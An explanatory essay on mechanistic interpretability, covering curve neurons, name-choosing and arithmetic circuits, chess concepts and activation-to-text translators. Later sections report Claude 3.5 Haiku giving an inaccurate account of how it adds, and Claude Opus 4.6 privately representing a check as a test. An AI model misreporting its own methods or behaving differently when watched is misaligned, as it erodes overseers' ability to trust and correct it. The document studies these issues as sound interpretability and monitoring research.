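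InceptionV1, the image network that Olah compared with the visual cortex, sorts photographs into categories. Although nobody trained it to find curves, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, identified ten neurons in an early layer that respond to them. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, and less as a curve rotates away from it.

One piece of evidence came from feature visualisation, which adjusts a picture's pixels step by step to make one neuron as active as possible. For these neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers set the method to produce varied pictures. The picture that activates a neuron most may be a poor guide to what usually activates it, so Cammarata sorted over 800 pieces of photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Nearly all the pieces that activated it strongly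 contained a curve of the right orientation.

Weak activations were harder to explain. Many came from pictures that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, though some of these did contain faint curves. Weighted by activation strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noise, which is plausible, but that is a lot for those two causes to explain.

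They also drew artificial curves so they could change the orientation, radius and colour one at a time. Some simple drawings activated the neurons far more than almost any photograph did. Colour made little difference, but barely visible changes in a curve's shape could change the activation a great deal. "Detects curves" is therefore a good summary of these neurons, but it does not predict every response.

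*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces how the network builds its curve detectors. Neurons in the first layers respond to short edges. Later neurons combine edges into lines and small arcs, and the curve neurons combine those. A neuron for an arch, for example, has positive parameters for rising lines on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its description is much shorter because the same pattern recurs at each orientation. For example, turning the explanation of the arch neuron upside down gives the explanation of the neuron for bowls.

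The researchers then tested their understanding by building replacement neurons. Olah's slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describe a small program that set the parameters of hundreds of neurons across five layers without copying them from InceptionV1. These hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the trained ones did. They were less reliable when colour and texture changed, so the explanation left out some of what makes the trained neurons work on photographs. Lillicrap and Kording's test of understanding was whether people could write a powerful image network without training it, and the hand-built neurons pass a version of that test for one small part of a network.

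Later work described the same neurons more simply. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a method that lets a single feature occupy several dimensions of a network's activity, and found one feature that covers curves of every orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, the activity traces a closed loop, and the ten neurons respond to different stretches of the loop.

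A simplified example shows how neurons can do this. Suppose a network represents a curve's orientation θ by the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. A neuron whose parameters are cos φ and sin φ then computes

cos φ · cos θ + sin φ · sin θ = cos(θ − φ),

which is largest when the curve's orientation is φ. If the neuron also subtracts 0.8, it is active only within about 37 degrees of φ, and ten such neurons spaced 36 degrees apart cover every orientation.

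The real loop is more complicated, with waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounting for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variation. The wave that repeats twice is the same for a curve and its upside-down version, which Fel and colleagues use to explain why some curve neurons respond to both. The earlier researchers described each neuron correctly, but the ten features they identified may be better described as one.

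### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it does this. In sentences with this pattern, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

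They proposed that the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. This is a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
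|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" appears twice and pass on where it first appeared |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Make later heads pay less attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do the name movers' job if those are switched off |

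The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name, which differs in detail from how a person might describe the task, as crossing out "John". When Wang and colleagues gave the model false information about that position, the right name lost much of its lead. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had little effect.

The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do in the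 altered sentences.

The researchers tested whether the 26 heads were enough by switching off all the others. The right name's average lead over the wrong one changed by only 13%, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, a kind of score called faithfulness. However, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so a good faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete.

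When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They therefore added a stricter test, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model have similar effects. The effects were similar when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads for which the two results differed by 87% of the original lead. The circuit therefore lacks parts that the full model can use.

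It also leaves out the networks of ordinary neurons that follow attention in each layer, which Wang and colleagues kept switched on throughout. The model could not do the task when only the first of these networks was on, so the 26 heads are not enough on their own.

### What a faithfulness score measures

*Interpretability in the Wild* became a standard test case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls the earlier paper's task the most replicated in the field. Researchers have therefore had many chances to check what the 87% means.

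Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such scores can change a lot with small choices about how to switch off parts of the network. One choice is what to replace a head's output with. If we use its average over many sentences in which one name appears twice, the average still carries the information that a name is repeated, so the circuit does not have to detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three different names, which makes the circuit's task harder.

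Researchers also choose whether to switch off whole heads or only the connections between them. Wang and colleagues described a circuit made of particular connections but tested it by switching off whole heads, which is a less demanding test. Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. A score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

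A circuit can also score well when it mixes several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined examples of two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. A standard method for finding circuits returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means as good as the full model. Circuits found for each task separately scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task, so the model does not seem to use one mechanism for both.

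Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of the task with two names, for example by adding a third person or using the passive, and compared 21 pairs of variants across three models. In only three pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 14 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in four pairs neither did. "The circuit for choosing the right name" may therefore be several overlapping circuits, each suited to certain kinds of sentence.

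*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that for an ordinarily trained model, a fairly small circuit reaches a score of 85–90% on this task, but getting close to 100% takes a much larger one. This fits von Neumann's fear that a description of visual analogy would keep growing as it covered more cases. It also suggests that a few heads account for most of the performance, while many others make small adjustments.

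Wang and colleagues separately tested whether the name movers copy names, and found that each of the three reliably raised the score of whatever name it attended to. These criticisms don't show otherwise. They mostly concern whether the list of parts is complete and whether it applies to other sentences. People therefore have a good outline of one method the model uses, but not a full account of how it chooses names.

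### Breaking a line at the right width

Some text files have a fixed line width, so each line ends with the last word that fits. To continue such a file, a language model has to predict where the line breaks go. A programmer would add the length of the next word to the number of characters already on the line, then compare the total with the limit. A model has to learn this without instructions, and it receives tokens rather than characters, so it must also learn how long each token is.

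*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, solves this problem. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens on the line and represents the total as a position along a curve in the space of its activations. Different features are active along different stretches of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which lets the model compare the total with the line width.

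A circle is enough to show how twisting can make a comparison. Put the count i at an angle of w·i and the line width k at w·k. Suppose an attention head turns the count's position by a further d steps and then measures how well it lines up with the position of the width:

cos(w(i + d)) · cos(wk) + sin(w(i + d)) · sin(wk) = cos(w(i + d − k)).

A head that turns the circle by d steps responds most strongly when i + d = k, where i is the number of characters on the line and k is the line width. This means that exactly d characters are left. With a width of 60 and 52 characters on the line, the head that turns the circle by eight steps responds most strongly. If the next word and the space before it need nine characters, the model should start a new line.

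This is the same trigonometry as in the clock algorithm, and a single circle has the same weakness, which is that it barely separates neighbouring counts. At two degrees per character, an error of one character lowers the result only from 1 to 0.9994. A curve that bends through more dimensions can keep neighbouring counts further apart.

Other researchers have asked how general this mechanism is. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for it in open-weight models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four other quantities, including how deeply a bracket is nested and how large a number is. They found similar curves for quantities that the model could work out from individual tokens. Quantities that depended on combining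 information across a text or understanding its meaning had more complicated representations or no coherent one. The line-length mechanism is therefore a poor guide to how models represent quantities in general.

### Did the researchers choose the easy parts?

People can describe curves, repeated names and line widths before they look inside a network. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to that task partly because success is "easy to score". Cammarata and colleagues liked curves partly because artificial ones are simple to draw. A critic can therefore object that these successes are weak evidence about the rest of a network, which may do things that nobody has words for.

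The objection is right that if researchers study only the parts they expect to understand, we cannot infer from their success rate how much of a network is understandable. The three mechanisms also perform only parts of larger tasks that people cannot specify or program. A rule for breaking lines covers only a small part of writing a good paragraph, and detecting a curve is only an early step in recognising a friend.

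Researchers have mostly not tried to explain the remaining parts, so those parts may still be intelligible. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* addresses the worry that researchers might understand only highly intuitive features. A systematic search of InceptionV1's early layers found 15 neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. The researchers had not expected such neurons, but they could easily describe them once they saw them. The mechanism for choosing names also contained surprises, such as the backup heads.

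A better reply would be to examine a whole network and count the successes. Olah's slides report that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including some 80% of those in the early layers. The share was therefore much lower in the later layers, where the network combines the evidence for a category. Some of the other neurons respond to several unrelated things, which may mean that the neuron is the wrong unit to study, not that the network lacks describable features. Fel and colleagues' single feature for curves shows how much the choice of unit can matter.

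Broader behaviours may also need longer explanations. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' tests to the way a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the full model, but the researchers found no minimal set of heads and instead describe what large groups of them do together. People may be able to understand such an account, though it would give less detail about individual heads and how they connect.

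### Concepts from a chess network

Researchers can also meet the objection by looking for concepts without choosing them in advance. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that it represents many concepts that human players use, though it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have.

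The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations, written as a list of numbers. Multiplying this list by the activations for a position, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They could search for candidate directions without knowing what the directions meant, by comparing the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction that used as few of the activations as possible and scored higher at every step of the preferred line than in the rejected lines, or lower if AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something.

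They then filtered the candidate concepts for usefulness and novelty. To test usefulness, they found positions that illustrated a concept and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later one in such positions. They then checked whether this student did better on the rest. Choosing only concepts that such a student did not yet know eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones.

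Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, the player tried about four puzzles, saw AlphaZero's moves for them, and then tried four new ones. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
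|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. All four improved overall, but four people are too few for a firm conclusion. The study also had no comparison group of players who saw AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced already look for such moves. The student network did have a comparison, and it learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

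In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put it on the same square, but first made a seemingly wasted move, placing the bishop further forward and provoking Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for two lesser pieces and still have the better position.

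### Learning a concept without being able to state it

The chess study answers part of the objection. The researchers did not start with a concept they could define, and they deliberately discarded ones that human games already seemed to contain. But they still selected concepts in another way, keeping only those that form a simple direction in the activations and that helped another network to learn. The concepts they discarded or never found could be much harder for people to grasp.

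Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues give some reason to expect this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. They call the deeper representations alien, which is too strong if it means beyond human understanding, because failing to find familiar concepts does not show that people could not learn the unfamiliar ones. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero, and the grandmasters seem to have learned at least some of them.

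The knowledge the grandmasters gained may itself be tacit. They studied examples, as Polanyi thought students must, and then found similar moves in new positions. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using threats against an opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term aims, but they warn that their descriptions may not capture its full depth and grant that it is not obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. Nobody has yet written instructions for AlphaZero's concepts like the sheet Biederman and Shiffrar produced in the chick-sexing experiment, which novices could use.

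The work on knots produced a theorem, which is closer to a written rule. The theorem's proof does not depend on the network, whereas a grandmaster's answer counted as correct only if AlphaZero agreed. Nobody had known of the connection that the theorem describes, so the researchers could not have chosen a task whose answer they already had.

But the knot researchers used the network only to find which measurements mattered, and worked out the rest themselves. They did not recover the network's algorithm, and their theorem is true of knots whether or not the network computed anything like it. People can therefore learn a new rule from a network that remains largely opaque. Conversely, Wang and colleagues explained much of a network's mechanism without learning anything new about choosing the right name.

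## Language models that use many partial rules

Developers train language models to predict text, but the models also learn some addition because some of that text contains sums. Researchers have looked inside several models to see how they add. One group found a large collection of partial rules rather than a single algorithm. If that is right, it isn't clear what stating such a model's method would mean.

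### A neuron for answers between 150 and 180

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find which parts of each model affect the answer. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the middle and later layers raise the scores of possible answers. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations, and needed only about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) per layer.

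Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one of them is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, so it ends up with the highest total even though no single neuron picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

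The researchers drew up a list of rule types by looking at neurons, and a program then matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type. The matching was lenient, requiring an overlap of just over 60% between the problems that activated a neuron and the problems a rule covers. Most of these neurons therefore have a roughly recognisable pattern, but the rules may not describe them exactly.

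The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They also tested each problem separately, and found that switching off neurons whose rules applied to it reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number whose rules did not.

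On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected mistakes when too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the rules added slightly less in total to the right answer's score. As with ARC's 432-parameter network, knowing what the parts do is not enough to predict the mistakes, because they depend on many small amounts.

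### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

They began with how the models represent a number a, and found that a combination of these quantities fits the activations well:

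a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first quantity grows steadily, and each of the others goes round a circle once every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Adding two numbers then means adding their turns on each circle, as in the clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, counting only the part of a turn left over after whole turns:

| Numbers per turn (T) | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this says about the answer |
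|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is close to 95 or 195 |

The circle of ten clearly separates 95 from 94 and 96, but not from 85. The circle of a hundred separates 95 from 85, but not clearly from 94 and 96. The straight part of the helix can rule out 195.

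The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activations with the values the helix formula gave for the correct number. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activations. A formula with the same number of terms, but built from powers of the first number, raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect.

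In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, which later layers convert into scores. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm. The helix for the sum is weak evidence for this, because any method of adding would produce one if the model represents its results the same way as its inputs.

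### Tracing 36 + 59

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues worked with features instead in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's neurons using a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used up to 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. They labelled the features from the texts that activated them.

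An attribution graph shows how the features that are active on one text lead to the model's next token. Features are points in the graph, and the strength of the arrow from one to another is

activation of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second.

The arrows leading into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. The remaining graph typically has a tenth of the points and accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour.

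*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also had arrows leading directly from Dallas to Austin.

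For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other found the exact last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

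The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. Suppose a neuron-like unit's total input for a + b is u(a) + v(b), where u and v are the contributions of the two numbers. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If a unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one of the totals on the right must be positive too. The unit is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect sums of exactly 5 in one step.

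A graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the real model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92. These results support the separation into size and last digit better than they support predictions of the exact answer.

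The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in texts that never mention addition. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

### What the model says it did

When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced its answer in that conversation and found the same two paths as before, not the schoolbook method.

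The researchers attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add because adding lowered the loss. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. The model's ability to add therefore resembles tacit knowledge, except that the model also gives a fluent but wrong account of its method, so asking a model how it works can't replace examining its internals.

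### Whether the accounts conflict

The first two studies both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain why one group found an algorithm and the other did not.

| Study | Models | Problems | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Four operations | Many independent rules of thumb |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Helices combined by the clock algorithm |
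| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Rough size and exact last digit, in parallel |
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer trained only on this task | Addition modulo 113 | Clock algorithm with five frequencies |

The accounts overlap more than their names suggest. If a neuron's input follows a wave that repeats every 100 and peaks when the sum is 65, and the neuron is active only when the wave is above 0.8, it will be active for sums from 55 to 75 and from 155 to 175. A wave that repeats every 10 and peaks at 5, with a threshold of 0.9, gives a neuron that is active only for sums ending in 5. So a neuron that appears to follow a range rule or a last-digit rule may be responding to one point on a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J follow waves with these periods. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as roughly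 high- and low-precision versions of the same method.

The researchers still disagree about how much the waves explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves only part of a more complicated mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found important features that waves do not describe, such as one for numbers starting with 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock algorithm may be one of several methods the models use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate model they tested, the helix for the sum mattered less than in the others. All three studies used models that treat a number like 36 as a single token. Gemma 2 9B reads one digit at a time, so it must need an additional mechanism to combine them.

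The small transformer combined partial answers too, since each of its five frequencies leaves some doubt about the sum. It can be said to use one algorithm because the same formula, with five values of k, covers most of what it does. A language model's rules for addition seem to need several formulas and a list of exceptions. Whether a model has "an algorithm" is then a matter of degree, depending on how much of its behaviour a short statement covers. For GPT-J, a short statement would cover much but not all of two-digit addition, and much less of what the model does with numbers in general. On three of five other tasks, including division and a simple equation, the helix accounted for less than a standard statistical summary of the activations.

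Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs give them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. On ordinary text, the substitute network for a smaller model matched that model's most likely next token only about half the time. For each text they study, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly but that nobody can interpret. They also take the attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

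Almost every graph contained several mechanisms working in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems able to describe the model faithfully. This is the best evidence so far for the premise that trained networks have no short description (P5), and the researchers were trying to find one. But it covers only one model and one set of tools, and a better choice of features might shrink the graph.

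### Does a model with mixed mechanisms understand?

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz consider such mixtures in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish three kinds of understanding that a model might have:

- Conceptual understanding: a feature connects the different forms in which the same thing appears.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects features in ways that match the facts, as in linking Dallas to Texas.
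- Principled understanding: a circuit takes the place of a collection of memorised facts, as when the modular addition network stopped relying on memorised pairs.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by a method somewhere between memorising facts and applying a principle. It has memorised "6 plus 9", but it uses that entry for every sum with those last digits, and in citations as well. Beckmann and Queloz argue that parallel mechanisms make a model's understanding radically different from a person's, and that we should stop asking for a yes-or-no answer about whether models understand. For addition, the difference is easy to exaggerate, since a person adding 36 and 59 may also remember that 6 + 9 is 15 and notice that the answer must be a little under 100.

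Parallel mechanisms make it harder to judge a model from a single circuit. The path through Texas would work for other cities in the state, but the direct link from Dallas to Austin might not. A researcher who has found only the path through Texas knows that the model can reason in two steps, but not how much its answer depends on that reasoning.

### Patterns that nobody can see

Most of the rules described so far have names, though clumsy ones. But Nikankin and colleagues found that 9% of the top neurons in their study matched none of their rule types, and they saw no clear pattern in the ones they inspected by hand. A network might depend on features that people have no words for.

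Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested something close to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A tiny change to the pixels, almost invisible to people, can make a network put a photograph in the wrong category. The researchers made such a change to every training photograph so that an existing network put it in the next category on a fixed list. They then relabelled each photograph with that category, so every label looked wrong to a person.

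They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If it had learned only from what people can see, it would have named the wrong category every time. It got 43.7% right, while guessing would give 10%. When they chose the new categories at random instead, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. So the invisible changes contained patterns that help predict what is in a photograph.

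Researchers replied in the journal *Distill* the same year. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could explain some of the success in the random version, but not the result with the fixed list. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes on unchanged pictures, which suggests that the second network was partly copying what the first one knew. Preetum Nakkiran constructed misleading changes from which a new network learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such changes exist. Their experiment shows only that some misleading changes contain useful patterns.

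This is strong evidence that a network's features need not be ones people would notice, but it does not show that people could never describe them. The psychologists who studied muscle twitches too slight to feel could still measure them, and researchers can likewise record an invisible pattern and amplify it. The experiment leaves open whether the result would have a short description or would be a long list of pixel statistics.

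### From complete accounts to translation

By late 2026, two of the best-known groups in the field had moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with direct practical value. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on safety research that could prove useful within 18 months, along with studies of models at other levels of abstraction.

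Lindsey reports that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate internal activity into text has made good progress. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main protection. The need for such tools is also growing, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. This change of priorities shows that people with excellent access and strong reasons to succeed expect more from partial explanations than from complete ones in the near future, though it does not prove that complete explanation is impossible.

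*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a passage of English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic explains that there is no correct description to compare the text with, because nobody knows in advance what an activation means. By contrast, *LatentQA* trains a decoder on a prepared collection of activations with questions and answers about them.

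In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to support such findings with other methods, because the tool's training does not directly reward explanations for being faithful, or even readable.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that rebuilding an activation from a text is the wrong test of whether the text explains it. A host may point out a guest as "the man drinking champagne", and everyone will look at the right person even if the glass contains apple juice. Similarly, a text can identify an activation while misdescribing what it does.

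Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, explanations of a model's activations became more useful for predicting its behaviour but also contained more details that the context did not support. A different training objective kept the gains and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the text that an activation came from, then have a separate model answer questions about it. People can read the reconstructed text to see what the answers are based on.

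A translator might also ignore most of the activation and paraphrase the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests translators on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The translations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, so they were not just repeating the text. The test is not conclusive, since a good enough translator might infer the word from the hints.

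### Who understands the translation

Opacity is relative to a knower, so a translation into English can make a model less opaque to one person and not to another. A reader who can't check the translation has to rely on the other network that produced it. The translation may still be useful, as a doctor's opinion often is, but the reader then depends on two processes they can't follow instead of one.

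Researchers with access to the model are better placed to check a translation. Duede and Davey's condition for learning mathematics from an opaque system was that people can check its output by transparent means. The second copy in an autoencoder fails that condition because it is a large network too. Intervening on the model comes closer to meeting it. If a translation indicates that the model suspects a test, researchers can suppress that activity and see whether the model behaves differently, without relying on the translator.

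Simpler translators are easier to trust. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. At each layer, it multiplies the activations by a fixed table of numbers. People can follow that calculation, but it produces individual tokens rather than a written explanation.

AI systems can use translations too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without it. Such an agent might give its users a reliable verdict they can act on, even if the model remains as opaque to them as before.

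Even a faithful translation describes what a model represents at one moment, not how the model computed it. For 36 + 59, translations at successive layers might read "a number ending in 6", "a sum near 92" and "95". These give the intermediate results, but finding the rules that lead from each to the next would still require something like an attribution graph, backed by interventions.

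## Whether the task or the way of training causes the opacity

Engineers usually train networks to reach a low loss, whether or not anyone can understand how the resulting network works. So when a trained network is opaque, the cause could be the task or this way of training. If a system people can understand does the same task equally well, the task does not force opacity.

### Three rules against 130 questions

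Courts in the United States use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again after release. The company keeps its formula secret, and each score requires more than 130 pieces of information about the person. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) compares COMPAS with a list of three if-then rules, and reports that the list uses only age and the number of past crimes but predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. A rule in such a list might predict an arrest for anyone with more than a certain number of past crimes. A program called CORELS, not a person, found the rules by searching the data for patterns.

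The short list is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 2% of forms with two entries. Judges can also see what the short list leaves out, whereas Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current crime.

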